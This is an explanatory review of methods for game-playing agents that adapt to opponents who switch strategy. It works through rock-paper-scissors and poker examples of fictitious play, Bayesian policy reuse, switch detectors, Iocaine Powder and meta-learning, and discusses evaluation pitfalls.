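# Rapid adaptation of game-playing agents to changing opponent strategies: methods, benchmarks and evaluation difficulties

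## What adapting to an opponent means

A game-playing agent adapts to an opponent when it uses what it has seen of that opponent's play to improve its own. For example, a poker program might start to bluff more after seeing a rival fold too often. Many of the strongest programs never adapt. Pluribus, which beat elite professionals at six-player Texas hold'em (Brown and Sandholm, 2019), plays a fixed strategy regardless of its opponents' habits. Such a program is hard to beat, but it wins less than it could against a player with a persistent weakness. Adaptive agents try to win more from such players, but they take risks that a fixed strategy avoids.

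Much of the research uses small games, where a researcher can calculate exactly what the best possible reply would earn. In rock-paper-scissors, this can be done by hand.

### A biased opponent at rock-paper-scissors

In rock-paper-scissors, two players choose rock, paper or scissors at the same moment. Rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper and paper beats rock. A win earns +1, a loss −1 and a tie 0, so the game is zero-sum, meaning one player's gain is always the other's loss. Each play of the game is a round. A match is a series of rounds against one opponent, and the agent may remember earlier rounds in the match.

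The bot R226BOT picks its move at random each round, playing rock 20% of the time, paper 20% and scissors 60%. *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors* (Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues, 2023) lists it in a collection of 43 programs from two programming competitions. An agent that always plays rock wins the 60% of rounds in which the bot plays scissors, loses the 20% in which it plays paper, and ties the rest. The agent averages 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 points a round, or about 400 points over 1,000 rounds, the match length in those competitions.

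If the bot then switches, without announcement, to 20% rock, 60% paper and 20% scissors, always playing rock wins 20% of rounds, loses 60%, and earns −0.4 per round on average. The best move is now scissors.

| The agent plays | Against 20% rock, 20% paper, 60% scissors | Against 20% rock, 60% paper, 20% scissors |
|---|---|---|
| Always rock | +0.4 | −0.4 |
| Always paper | −0.4 | 0 |
| Always scissors | 0 | +0.4 |
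| Each move a third of the time | 0 | 0 |

If the bot plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities r, p and s, rock earns s − p a round on average, paper earns r − s and scissors earns p − r.

### Safe play and profitable play

A best response is the strategy that earns most against a given opponent strategy. Here it is rock before the switch and scissors after it. The bottom row of the table shows the equilibrium strategy, which chooses each move with probability one third. It wins a third of its rounds and loses a third whatever the opponent does, so its average payoff is always 0. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy guarantees the value of the game against any opponent, and the value of rock-paper-scissors is 0. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017) calls the payoff that a player can guarantee in this way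 the security level.

Exploitation means using a particular opponent's mistakes to win more than equilibrium play would. Always-rock exploits the original bot for 0.4 a round. A strategy's exploitability is how much a perfectly informed opponent could win against it, beyond the value of the game. The bot's exploitability is 0.4 a round and the equilibrium strategy's is 0. Always-rock has an exploitability of 1, since an opponent who knows about it plays paper and wins every time. The agent that wins the most against the bot is therefore easier to exploit than the bot itself. Brown and Sandholm give this as a reason for caution, because an opponent can change strategy at any moment and exploit an agent that has moved away from equilibrium to punish a weakness.

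Robustness and adaptation are thus separate qualities. The equilibrium player is robust without adapting. The bot's switch doesn't change its expected score, and it could play the whole match without looking at the opponent's moves. But it doesn't win on average either. In *RoShamBo Programming Competition*, Billings (1999) refused to accept a purely random program and told would-be entrants that nobody should want to submit one, since it was certain to finish in the middle of the field. He distinguished "optimal" play, which cannot lose on average, from "maximal" play, which takes risks to exploit an opponent's weaknesses. Consistent with this, Lanctot and colleagues later found that uniform random play averaged 0 points a match against the whole collection of programs, while the best program averaged 288. They argue that an evaluation needs both the average return and the loss to the worst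 possible opponent, because neither alone identifies a good agent.

Two features of rock-paper-scissors do not carry over to richer games. In poker, as Brown and Sandholm point out, an equilibrium player profits from an opponent's errors because bad decisions cost money against sound play. A winning score in poker is therefore no proof of adaptation, and the gain from adapting is only what an agent wins beyond what an equilibrium player would. The equilibrium guarantee against losing on average also applies only to two-player games. Pluribus, which plays six-player poker, has no such proof, and its designers rely instead on its results against professionals.

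How much an agent can gain by adapting also depends on the opponent. Against a rock-paper-scissors player at equilibrium, every strategy earns 0 on average, so adapting gains nothing. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) reports that in Leduc hold'em, a small form of poker common in research, its agent gained most from reckless opponents and almost nothing from very cautious ones, against whom even a best response could win little. For this reason, it also reports each result as a share of what the best response would have earned.

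### Noticing, identifying, replying

When the bot switches strategy, an agent that has been playing rock has to notice the change, identify the new strategy, and play a good reply to it, and each of these steps can fail independently.

The detection delay is the number of rounds between the opponent's switch and the agent's recognition of it. In the example, the agent loses 0.8 points per round of delay compared with playing scissors, and 0.4 compared with equilibrium play. The delay can be very long, as with a sample program posted by Billings that counts the opponent's moves from the start of the match and plays whatever beats the most common one. In a 1,000-round match against a bot that switches after round 500, the program settles on rock in the first half and collects about 200 points. By then it has counted roughly 300 scissors and 100 papers. Each further round adds 0.6 papers and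 0.2 scissors on average, so paper needs about 500 more rounds to catch up, and only 500 remain. The program therefore plays rock throughout the second half, loses its 200 points and finishes near 0. An agent that switched to scissors at once would have finished near 400. An equilibrium player would also have finished near 0, so the final score cannot distinguish a program that adapted well and then stopped from one that never adapted.

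An agent can also notice that rock has stopped winning but misread the reason. If it concludes that the bot now favours rock, it switches to paper, which stops the losses but earns 0 instead of a gain. In *The Effects of Prior Learned Strategies on Updating an Opponent's Strategy* (2014), human players faced a rock-paper-scissors computer that switched from one bias to another. In general, they adjusted more efficiently when the new strategy was more like the old one.

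Predicting an opponent accurately does not guarantee a good reply, so prediction accuracy is a poor proxy for payoff. *Epistemic Social Learning* (Shukla, Jaiswal and colleagues, 2026) tested four learning methods on twelve games in which each player had three moves to choose from, against opponents that switched strategy during 1,000 rounds. One method, a filter built to expect switches, predicted the opponents' moves best after a switch but earned the least. Its total shortfall against a best response in the periods after switches averaged 208, compared with 163 for the paper's own method, which predicted less accurately. The methods chose different moves and therefore saw different evidence, so the comparison cannot isolate why the better predictor did worse.

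Some changes in an opponent's strategy leave the best response the same. Shukla and colleagues also imposed shifts of three sizes, measured by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in the probabilities of the moves. Across 36 conditions, shifts of 0.10 changed the best response in 5, shifts of 0.30 in 10, and shifts of 0.70 in 26. If the bot moves from 60% to 50% scissors and from 20% to 30% paper, a shift of 0.10, rock still earns the most, though only +0.2. An agent that keeps playing rock is still right to do so, and a test that looked for a change in its behaviour would wrongly penalise it. The full switch in the example is a shift of 0.4 and does change the best response.

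These steps describe what adapting achieves, and an agent need not have a separate component for each. An opponent model is an agent's estimate of how its opponent plays. It may be explicit, like a table of move counts, or implicit in a neural network. Caen et al. (2026), in *StratFormer*, observe that earlier systems generally use one module to estimate the opponent's behaviour and another to choose the response. Their own agent is a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, and it picks a move directly from the history of play, without a separate inference module. Testers can still check when such an agent's play changed and whether the new play suited the opponent.

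### Opponents that stay, switch or learn

A fixed opponent keeps one strategy for the whole match. A switching opponent changes strategy regardless of what the agent does, as the bot does in the example, while a learning opponent changes in response to the agent's play. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues instead classify opponents by how much their strategy changes from one round to the next: not at all, slowly (the distance between successive strategies stays below a small bound) or abruptly. Both classifications are useful, since a learning opponent may change slowly or abruptly, but the cause of the change matters more when designing a test. Every agent in a test can face the same switching opponent on the same schedule, as in the experiments of Shukla and colleagues, where opponents switched every 200 rounds and also at random moments. Two agents never face quite the same learning opponent,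 because each agent's play affects how its opponent changes.

Exploiting a weakness in an opponent that learns also leads it to correct that weakness. *Sequential Selection against an Adaptive Opponent* (2026) analyses a player who tries out strategies in practice games before choosing one for the next game. The player can find out whether a strategy works only by using it, and each use reveals the strategy to the opponent, so a run of past wins can overstate the chance of winning the next game. Against the fixed bot, by contrast, 100 rounds of success with rock are good evidence that rock will work in round 101.

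Some opponents are hard to classify as stationary or changing. One program in the collection, COPYBOT, always plays the move that beats the agent's previous move. Its moves depend on the agent's, but its rule never changes, so Hernandez-Leal and colleagues would class it as stationary. The agent's best response is also a fixed rule. It should play scissors after its own rock, paper after its own scissors, and rock after its own paper. This wins every round. But to an agent that always plays rock, COPYBOT looks exactly like a bot that always plays paper. If the agent responds by switching permanently to scissors, it wins one round and loses all the rest. Shukla and colleagues describe the general problem that an agent's own moves determine what evidence it gets, so two opponents can look identical under its current play and still require different replies.

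Psychologists have tested people against the same kinds of opponent. *A micro-genesis account of longer-form reinforcement learning in structured and unstructured environments* describes experiments with an unexploitable computer player, an exploitable one that chose the same move 66.67% of the time, and an exploiting one that countered the participant's last three moves over the next three rounds.

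### Time scales, and what "rapid" refers to

An agent can store what it learns about opponents in several places, and the place decides how soon the lesson takes effect.

Within a match, the agent adapts using the rounds it has just played. Billings's rules allowed only this kind of adaptation, because opponents were anonymous and programs kept no memory between matches. When a neural network adapts by reading the history of play, without changing its weights (the numbers that training sets), the process is called in-context adaptation.

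Between matches, an agent can keep written notes or revise the program that plays for it. In *From Player to Master*, Cai, Guo and colleagues (2026) pair a language model that plays rock-paper-scissors with a second model that updates a short written memory after every six-round game. The memory holds a diagnosis of the opponent, current beliefs and how well each is confirmed, and advice for the next game. The player's weights stay frozen. *Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top?* (2026) describes a competition in which AI agents, also with fixed weights, study match results and revise the code of a separate game-playing program. Stored lessons can become outdated. For example, a note that the opponent favours scissors does harm after the opponent changes strategy. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, warns that a summary may omit an exception and that a saved skill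 may depend on conditions that no longer hold.

Retraining changes the weights and takes far longer. Lanctot and colleagues trained their baseline learning agents for 700,000 to 1 million matches of 1,000 rounds each, over about twelve days. Pluribus took eight days on a 64-core server to compute its core strategy, and then played without adapting to its opponents.

Whether adaptation is rapid depends on whether it is measured in rounds, computation or matches. *Scalable Opponent Strategy Estimation in Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) tests a method on Leduc hold'em against fixed opponents whose strategies its library can represent. Within 110 rounds the method's regret, the payoff it missed compared with a stated alternative, fell below 0.01 on a normalised scale. That is fast in rounds, but the method also runs up to 100 optimisation steps after each round, or as many as 11,000 in total.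 In the rock-paper-scissors competitions, a program had to finish all 1,000 rounds within one second, about a millisecond for each. Measured in matches, 110 rounds would fill about a ninth of one competition match, or more than eighteen of the six-round games that Cai and colleagues use.

Shukla and colleagues describe a method with a fast level, which updates beliefs about the current opponent after every observation, and a slow level, which revises a shared library of opponent types. "Slow" is relative here, since in their main experiments that level updates after every two observations. Clock time is the natural unit for measuring adaptation speed when an agent has a deadline, as in *The Othello AI Arena* (2025), a contest that gives systems limited time to adapt to unfamiliar boards (though not to unfamiliar opponents). During a match, rounds usually matter most, because the opponent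 gains from every round the agent spends finding out what has changed.

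## Inferring the opponent's strategy and detecting a change

Many agents keep an explicit model of the opponent and use it to choose their moves. Their adaptation speed is easy to analyse because we can calculate how much each observed move changes the model. The examples below use the bot from the previous section, which has a scissors-heavy strategy (20% rock, 20% paper, 60% scissors) and a paper-heavy strategy (20% rock, 60% paper, 20% scissors).

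### Counting moves

The simplest method counts the opponent's past moves, treats the proportions as the opponent's strategy, and plays the best response to them. George Brown introduced it in 1951 as fictitious play. *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried, 2025) describes a common refinement that starts each count at a positive number, so that the first few moves do not swing the estimate too far. If each count starts at 2, an agent that has seen two rocks, two papers and six scissors estimates 25%, 25% and 50%. If the opponent never changes strategy, the estimate approaches the true strategy as rounds accumulate.

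Suppose the bot switches from scissors-heavy to paper-heavy after round 500. By round 750 it has played about 150 rocks, 250 papers and 350 scissors. The sample program posted by Billings responds only to the bot's most common move, so it still plays rock. Against these counts, rock would have earned 350 − 250 = 100 points and scissors 250 − 150 = 100, so a fictitious player is about to change to scissors. The fictitious player loses about 100 points between rounds 500 and 750 and wins them back by round 1,000. Because it takes the whole distribution of moves into account, it finishes with about 200 points, while the sample program finishes near 0.

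Even so, the delay is half as long as the stretch before the switch, so after a switch at round 5,000 the agent would need another 2,500 rounds to adapt. The usual fix is to forget old rounds. If the agent counts only the last W rounds, it changes to scissors about W/3 rounds after the switch, which is 33 rounds for a window of 100 and about 3 for a window of 10. But with a short window, chance can easily mislead the agent. Four papers in ten rounds are enough to make scissors look better than rock, and the scissors-heavy bot plays at least that many in 12% of ten-round windows even without a switch.

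### Weighing known strategies

An agent needs less evidence if it knows in advance which strategies the opponent might use. Suppose it knows that the bot is either scissors-heavy or paper-heavy. The paper-heavy strategy plays paper 60% of the time and the scissors-heavy strategy plays it 20% of the time, so by Bayes' rule each paper multiplies the odds of paper-heavy by 3. Each scissors multiplies them by 1/3, and each rock leaves them unchanged.

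Taking logarithms turns these multiplications into additions. Each time the opponent plays paper, the agent adds ln 3, or about 1.1 nats (units of evidence on the natural-log scale), and it subtracts the same amount for scissors. Against the paper-heavy bot, the agent gains 0.6 × 1.1 − 0.2 × 1.1 = 0.44 nats a round on average. For 95% confidence, the agent needs odds of 19 to 1, or 2.9 nats, which takes about 7 rounds if it starts from even odds.

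The agent should change its move well before it is 95% confident that the opponent has switched to the paper-heavy strategy. If b is the probability it gives to that strategy, rock earns 0.4 − 0.8b on average and scissors earns 0.4b, so scissors is the better move once b passes one third. A tester who records when an agent becomes confident will therefore report a longer delay than one who records when its play changes.

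The agent adapts slowly if the bot has played one strategy for a long time before switching. After 100 scissors-heavy rounds, the agent has seen about 60 scissors and 20 papers, and the odds against paper-heavy are 3^40, or about 10 billion billion, to 1. If the bot then switches to paper-heavy, each round shifts the log odds back by an average of 0.44 nats, so the odds take about 100 more rounds to return to even. The agent applies Bayes' rule correctly, but it is slow to detect the switch because it assumes that the bot keeps one strategy for the whole match.

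The remedy is to assume that the bot has some chance of switching each round, for example 1%. Before each round, the agent moves 1% of the probability it gives to each strategy over to the other one. The probability of paper-heavy then never falls below 1%, however long the scissors-heavy stretch. Getting from odds of 99 to 1 against paper-heavy back to even odds takes 4.6 nats of evidence, or about 10 rounds.

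The drawback is false alarms. Three papers in a row now always make the agent change to scissors, even if the bot has not switched, and the scissors-heavy bot produces such a run about six times in 1,000 rounds. The table shows how the assumed chance of a switch affects both kinds of error.

| Assumed chance of a switch each round | Rounds to return to even odds after a switch | Share of rounds misplayed when the bot never switches |
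|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 100, after 100 rounds of the old strategy | Almost none |
| 0.1% | About 16 | About 0.4% |
| 1% | About 10 | About 4% |
| 10% | About 5 | At least 25% |

During a false alarm, the agent loses 0.4 points a round, because scissors earns 0 against the scissors-heavy bot and rock earns 0.4. With the 1% assumption, it loses 15 to 20 points over 1,000 rounds without a switch. If the bot switches once after 100 rounds, the agent recovers several times that amount, because it avoids about 90 rounds of delay at 0.8 points each. The 10% assumption would make sense only against an opponent that switches very often, because the agent loses at least 100 points per 1,000 rounds with it.

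This inference depends on the opponent's true strategy being on the agent's list. A rock-heavy bot (60% rock, 20% paper, 20% scissors) that isn't on the list plays paper and scissors equally often, so the agent's odds drift without settling. The agent alternates between rock, which earns 0 on average, and scissors, which loses 0.4 a round. It never tries paper, which would earn 0.4 a round.

### Reusing stored replies

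An agent that has identified its opponent can work out the best response immediately in rock-paper-scissors, but in a larger game, finding a good response may take days of training. Rosman, Hawasly and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *Bayesian Policy Reuse*, proposed doing this training in advance. Their agent has a library of policies, each a complete rule for choosing actions, and a record of how well each policy performed on each type of task during training. It also has a model of the signals that each policy tends to produce on each type. A signal can be anything related to performance, such as the moves observed or the total score. When the agent meets an unfamiliar task, it picks a policy, plays one episode, uses the resulting signal to update its belief about the task's type by Bayes' rule, and picks again.

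One of their examples is a robot golfer that has four clubs but only three shots and cannot measure the distance to the hole. It has practised on holes at 110, 150, 170 and 220 yards and can judge only roughly where each ball lands. Since it knows how every club performed on each practice hole, one shot with any club is evidence about all four, so the robot can choose a good club without trying each one. For the rock-paper-scissors bot, the library would contain "always rock" and "always scissors", and the record of earnings would be the payoff table in the previous section.

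An agent that always chooses the policy with the highest expected return can get stuck, because that policy may not produce the evidence that another is better. Rosman and colleagues therefore consider several ways of exploring. The agent can sample a type from its belief and play the best policy for that type, or it can add a bonus to the score of policies whose results would reduce its uncertainty. It can also weight the value of information by the number of episodes left, so that it explores less as the end approaches.

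They also show that an agent can treat two tasks as one type if the return of each policy in the library differs by at most a small amount between them. Merging the tasks then lowers the agent's return by at most that amount. But they measure regret against the best policy in the library, so an agent can have no regret and still play badly if the library has no good reply. An evaluation of such a method should also report the gap to the true best response.

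*Identifying and Tracking Switching, Non-Stationary Opponents* (Hernandez-Leal, Taylor and colleagues, 2016) adapts the method to opponents that switch strategy. In the adapted version, BPR+, the types are opponent strategies and the library holds a best response to each. BPR+ adds a small constant to every belief so that none can reach zero, which has much the same effect as assuming a small chance of a switch.

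BPR+ also keeps exploring after it has found a good reply, because a good reply can hide a switch in the opponent's strategy. Its tests used the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Two well-known strategies for this game are Tit-for-Tat, which copies the other player's last move, and Pavlov, which cooperates if both players made the same move last time and defects otherwise. Both always cooperate with an agent that always cooperates, so the agent cannot notice a switch between them. If the agent defects once and then goes back to cooperating, both strategies defect in the round after its defection. Tit-for-Tat then cooperates again, but Pavlov keeps defecting until the agent defects again.

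BPR+ detects strategies missing from its library by tracking how probable recent rewards were under each known strategy. If the average over recent rounds falls below a threshold for all of them, it starts to learn a new model. In the rock-paper-scissors example, the correct model gives the bot's moves an average probability of 0.44. Against the rock-heavy bot, both known models average only 0.28, so with a threshold of about 0.35, BPR+ would detect that neither fits. It then explores to learn how the opponent responds, computes a best response, and adds it to the library. The method assumes that the opponent keeps the same strategy during this process, so frequent switches could make the new model inaccurate.

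Later methods extended BPR+ to larger games and more sophisticated opponents. *A Deep Bayesian Policy Reuse Approach Against Non-Stationary Agents* adds a neural network, for games too large for tables, and revises the belief update to identify opponents more accurately. In *Towards Efficient Detection and Optimal Response against Sophisticated Opponents*, Yang, Hao and colleagues (2018) consider an opponent that itself uses Bayesian policy reuse. Their agent estimates what the opponent believes about it, predicts the opponent's reply, and combines this prediction with its own direct estimate. It relies less on the prediction when its win rate drops, so it can still handle simple opponents. In the experiments, a longer memory of results made detecting new strategies more accurate but slower.

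### Watching for prediction errors

Some agents use a separate detector to signal when their current model of the opponent no longer fits. Hernandez-Leal, Zhan and colleagues (2017), in *Efficiently detecting switches against non-stationary opponents*, proved that their detector, DriftER, finds switches with high probability. Mridul, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Opponent Policy Detection in Multi-Agent MDPs*, criticize BPR+ and its deep version for relying on reward signals, which they say suit games with short episodes but not continuous play. Their detector, OPS-DeMo, uses only the opponent's observed actions.

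It gives each move an error equal to 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to it. Under the scissors-heavy model, scissors has an error of 0.4, and rock and paper have errors of 0.8. Even when the model is right, the average error is 0.56, so a running total would grow forever. OPS-DeMo therefore subtracts an allowance each round. The allowance lies between 0.56 and 0.67, the average error if the opponent chose its moves uniformly at random. A setting called the strictness factor, α, fixes the exact point:

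allowance = α × 0.56 + (1 − α) × 0.67

At a strictness of 0.9, the allowance is 0.571. While the bot stays scissors-heavy, the running error falls by about 0.011 a round on average, with a floor of zero. After the switch to paper-heavy, the average error rises to 0.72 and the running error climbs by about 0.15 a round. When the running error reaches a threshold, OPS-DeMo detects a switch, adopts the stored model with the lowest running error, and halves that model's error so that the model is not dropped straight away. With a threshold of 3, detection would take about 20 rounds.

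Raising the strictness makes the detector faster but less tolerant of chance. In this example, going from 0.8 to 0.99 increases the running error's climb after a switch only from 0.139 to 0.159 a round, but shrinks its average fall before a switch from 0.021 to 0.001. A single rock or paper adds more than 0.2, so at 0.99 chance alone would often push the running error to the threshold. Mridul and colleagues found that accuracy rose with strictness across the same range, though they warn of false positives. Their simulated agents probably moved more predictably than this bot, which would make high strictness safer.

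The detector also fails when the agent's current model of the opponent is uniform random play. Every move then has an error of 0.67, which equals the allowance, so the running error stays at zero whatever the opponent does. In rock-paper-scissors, uniform play is the equilibrium strategy, so an agent that believed its opponent was playing it would never learn otherwise from this test. Mridul and colleagues list uniform strategies as a problem for future work.

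OPS-DeMo was tested in a simulation in which two predators chase two prey on a 10-by-10 grid. One predator switched its target every 100 steps, and the second had to work out which prey its partner was chasing and go after the other one. OPS-DeMo averaged 89.97 points an episode, against 60.14 for a single policy trained by a standard reinforcement-learning method. Although the paper's title refers to an opponent, the agent was adapting to a teammate with only two strategies, and OPS-DeMo had a stored model of each and a trained reply to it. The comparison policy had no memory of its partner's past actions, so the test shows that tracking a partner helps, but not that a running error tracks better than Bayes' rule would.

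### Scoring every candidate: Iocaine Powder

An agent that always plays the best response to its own prediction is itself predictable. An opponent that keeps the same counts can work out the agent's next move and beat it every time. Dan Egnor's Iocaine Powder, which won the first of Billings's competitions, deals with this by building six strategies from every predictor.

Bozsolik explains the construction in *Opponent Modelling in RoShamBo*. Suppose a predictor expects the opponent to play scissors. The agent could reply with rock, but an opponent who foresees this will play paper, so the agent could play scissors instead. An opponent who foresees that will play rock, and the agent could answer with paper. One more step leads back to rock, so there are only three such strategies. The program builds three more by applying the predictor to its own past moves, to predict what an opponent using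 the same predictor would expect from it. The table shows all six for a moment when the predictor expects scissors from the opponent and rock from the agent.

| What the agent assumes | Opponent's expected move | Agent's move |
|---|---|---|
| The prediction about the opponent is right | Scissors | Rock |
| The opponent expects rock | Paper | Scissors |
| The opponent expects scissors | Rock | Paper |
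| The opponent predicts the agent's rock | Paper | Scissors |
| The opponent expects that scissors | Rock | Paper |
| The opponent expects that paper | Scissors | Rock |

The six strategies recommend each move twice, so Iocaine Powder chooses between them by their past results. After each round, it calculates what every strategy would have scored against the opponent's actual move, including those it did not play, and then follows the one with the best record. It has three kinds of predictor. One counts the opponent's moves, one searches the history for earlier occurrences of the latest sequence of moves and predicts whatever followed, and one guesses at random. Lanctot and colleagues note that the history search runs with six different history sizes. If a stronger opponent defeats all the other strategies, random guessing has the best record, so the program plays randomly, which cannot lose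 on average.

This arrangement can adapt to a switch even when the prediction is out of date. After the bot becomes paper-heavy, a predictor that counts every move since the start still predicts scissors. But the second strategy in the table responds to that prediction by playing scissors, which is now the best move. The agent only needs to detect that the second strategy has started to score better than the first.

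How soon the program detects a change depends on how far back its scores go. Iocaine Powder keeps scores over several windows, such as the last 1,000, 100 and 10 rounds, and uses the window that has worked best over the whole match. Suppose a simplified version has only the first two strategies and two windows, the last ten rounds and the whole match, and the bot switches after round 500. Whole-match scores would take 250 rounds to favour the second strategy. Ten-round scores need only about 3, but by round 500 the short window is about 24 points behind, because chance runs of papers repeatedly made it favour the wrong strategy. After the switch, it gains about 0.75 points a round on the long window and overtakes it in about 35 rounds. The program adapts much faster than fictitious play, but it needs some time to learn which memory length suits the opponent.

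*Rock paper scissors algorithms* (2011), a guide by a programmer of competition bots, describes other ways of scoring strategies. One multiplies all scores by about 0.9 after each round, so older results count less. Another resets a strategy's score to zero whenever it loses a round, which reacts to switches very quickly but fails against opponents that play partly at random. Against the bot in this example, always-rock loses 20% of rounds, so its score would be reset every five rounds on average.

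Iocaine Powder does not disguise its own play, and Bozsolik expects that a program written specifically to beat it would succeed. However, he judges the approach robust against a variety of opponents.

### Hidden cards

In rock-paper-scissors, every round reveals the opponent's whole decision, but in poker a player's decision depends on private cards, which usually stay hidden when someone folds.

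Kuhn poker is a two-player form of poker with three cards, a jack, a queen and a king. Each player puts in one dollar, receives one card and may bet one more dollar. If one player bets and the other folds, the bettor never sees the folded card. If the other calls, both cards are shown. An agent that counted only the hands shown after its own bets would therefore conclude that the opponent never folds a jack, however often it does.

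A correct calculation has to consider every card that the opponent could have held. Suppose that the agent bets with a king and has two theories about its opponent. Under the first, the opponent always calls with a queen and always folds a jack. Under the second, it calls half the time with either card. Both theories give a fold a probability of one half, so a fold is not evidence for either. A call with a queen is twice as likely under the first theory, and a call with a jack rules that theory out. If the first theory is true, the agent needs five calls with a queen to be 95% sure of it. The agent holds a king and the opponent a queen in one hand in six, so reaching that confidence from these hands alone would take about 30 deals, compared with about 7 rounds in the rock-paper-scissors example.

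*Bayes' Bluff* (Southey, Bowling and colleagues, 2012) applied this reasoning to larger poker games. Considering every possible opponent strategy would take too much computation, so the agent drew 1,000 strategies at random before the match and used Bayes' rule to weigh only those. In Leduc hold'em, against opponents drawn from the same distribution as the samples, it earned more over 200 hands than a leading program that modelled opponents by counting. *Bayes' Bluff* notes that this is the best possible case for a Bayesian method. In full Texas hold'em, where the agent used an expert-designed model of typical players, the advantage over counting was small and appeared only late in the match.

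A few unlucky hands could also lead the counting program to estimate that its opponent always held a winning hand in a certain situation. It would then fold whenever that situation arose, so it would never see the opponent's cards or correct the mistake. The Bayesian agent's starting assumptions made such extreme estimates less likely.

But when strategies are sampled in advance, the agent can become confident in a wrong one. In matches against an equilibrium player, Southey and colleagues saw almost all the probability settle on a single sampled strategy in under 20 hands. Ganzfried proved that the agent can keep the wrong model forever, even in rock-paper-scissors against an opponent whose strategy never changes. In one of his examples, the opponent plays each move a third of the time, which is the average of the three sampled strategies. The probability still ends up entirely on one of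 them, which plays 20% rock, 40% paper and 40% scissors.

A wrong model can still lead to the right reply. In his other example, the opponent plays 80% rock and the closest sample plays 50% rock, and paper is the best response to both. But if the scissors-heavy bot faces an agent with two samples, one uniform and one with 10% rock, 40% paper and 50% scissors, the agent chooses the wrong reply. The second sample fits better, so the agent settles on it and plays the best response to it, which is scissors. Against the real bot, scissors earns 0, and the agent misses 0.4 points a round for the rest of the match. More samples make this less likely, but covering a large game well would take far too many.

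Ganzfried addresses this by searching all possible strategies for the most probable one. If a strategy is described by the probability of each complete sequence of the opponent's actions, the probability of any observed hand is a weighted sum of those probabilities, even when a card stays hidden. The search then has a single peak, which a standard optimisation method can find. In Kuhn poker, against 100 randomly drawn opponents that never changed strategy, the new method was earning 0.573 a hand after 3,000 hands. A best response to each opponent's true strategy would have earned 0.576, and the best of the three sampling methods earned 0.557. The best equilibrium strategy for each opponent earned only 0.173, so even the sampling methods captured most of the available gain. They used only ten samples each, and more samples would probably have narrowed their gap with the new method.

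The proof that the model approaches the opponent's true strategy assumes that the agent keeps making observations that together identify that strategy. Playing the best response to the current model does not guarantee such observations, for the same reason that a cooperating agent cannot tell Tit-for-Tat from Pavlov. The method also weights every past hand equally, so if the opponent switched strategy, the old hands would slow the model's adjustment, as old rounds do in fictitious play.

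## Training an agent to adapt from experience

The agents described so far update their beliefs by rules that people wrote, such as counting moves or applying Bayes' rule. An agent can instead learn its update rule through training. It plays many different opponents and earns rewards for how well it does after a little experience with each one. Researchers call this meta-learning, or learning to learn. Some of the resulting agents adapt by changing their weights during the match. Others keep their weights fixed and adapt in context, by reading the record of play.

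### Finding weights that adapt quickly

A neural network normally learns by gradient steps. After some play, the training algorithm works out how a small change to each weight would have affected the reward, then moves all the weights slightly in the direction that increases it. From an ordinary starting point, a few steps achieve very little. For example, suppose a rock-paper-scissors agent has three weights, one score for each move, and plays each move with a probability proportional to e raised to its score. With all scores at zero, it plays the equilibrium strategy. Against the scissors-heavy bot, a gradient step of size 0.1 raises the score of rock by 0.013 and lowers that of paper by the same amount. After three steps, the agent plays rock 34.7% of the time and earns about 0.01 a round, while always playing rock would earn 0.4.

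Now consider a second agent, whose scores are each ten times their weights. It also starts by playing each move a third of the time, but the same step moves its scores 100 times as far, because the multiplier enlarges both the gradient and the effect of the change. After one step, it plays rock 75% of the time and earns 0.28 a round. Two agents can therefore play identically before a match and adapt at very different speeds. Gradient-based meta-learning searches for weights that respond like the second agent's.

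It does this with two nested updates. The inner update rehearses what the agent will do in a match. The agent plays a few rounds against an opponent and takes one or more gradient steps:

adapted weights = starting weights − step size × gradient of the loss in those rounds

The loss is the reward with its sign reversed. The outer update changes the starting weights to reduce the adapted weights' loss in further rounds. Training therefore scores the starting weights only by how well the agent plays after adapting.

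Large steps, like a short memory, can let chance send the agent the wrong way. Ordinary gradient steps also use less of the evidence than counting the bot's moves does, because they learn only from the moves the agent played. After 20 rounds of equilibrium play against the scissors-heavy bot, the agent's own rewards wrongly favor scissors over rock about 15% of the time, compared with about 9% for counting.

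### Simulated wrestling

Chelsea Finn and colleagues introduced this two-level update in 2017 as model-agnostic meta-learning and tested it on tasks without opponents. *Continuous Adaptation via Meta-Learning in Nonstationary and Competitive Environments* (Al-Shedivat, Bansal and colleagues, 2017) extended it to opponents that keep changing. Its inner update uses bouts against the current opponent, but its outer update scores the adapted agent against the opponent's next version, so training rewards the agent for anticipating how the opponent will change. The method learns the step sizes as well as the starting weights.

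The method was tested in RoboSumo, a simulated ring where a many-legged robot wins by pushing its opponent out or making the opponent's body touch the ground. In the test, called an iterated adaptation game, two robots meet for many blocks of bouts, and both may update their play between blocks. A robot wins the game by taking most of the blocks, with a margin of at least 5%.

For the main experiment, the researchers had saved a copy of each opponent after every iteration of its training, and each block brought in the next copy. The opponent improved on the same schedule whatever the agent did, so it was a switching opponent that changed in small steps, although the researchers describe it as a learning opponent. The fixed schedule let every method face the same sequence. The agent had three bouts per block to adapt, while the opponent had trained on 90 bouts between one copy and the next.

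In most cases, the meta-learned agents raised their win rates within about 100 bouts. The other agents' win rates often fell as the opponent improved. One of these agents never adapted, another kept running the ordinary training algorithm during the match, and a third carried its recurrent neural network's memory from bout to bout, an early form of in-context adaptation.

The meta-learned agent's advantage depended on data being scarce. When the researchers varied the length of a block from 3 to 90 bouts, the agent that kept training became competitive above about 50. The meta-learned agent did about equally well at every length, because it always took three gradient steps from the same starting weights and so gained little from extra bouts. The researchers restarted from those weights each time because updates that built on one another tended to become unstable in training.

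An agent whose weights were chosen for adapting may also play badly at first. In a separate test, a six-legged robot gradually lost the use of two legs over seven episodes. The meta-learned agent did worse than the others in the first episode, caught up after one or two, and was far ahead by the sixth and seventh. A test that stopped after three episodes would have missed most of the benefit.

Al-Shedivat and colleagues also thought that their method was unlikely to work if rewards were rare. Their wrestlers received points during each bout, including at test time, for actions such as moving towards the opponent. Rock-paper-scissors gives a reward every round, but many games give one only at the end.

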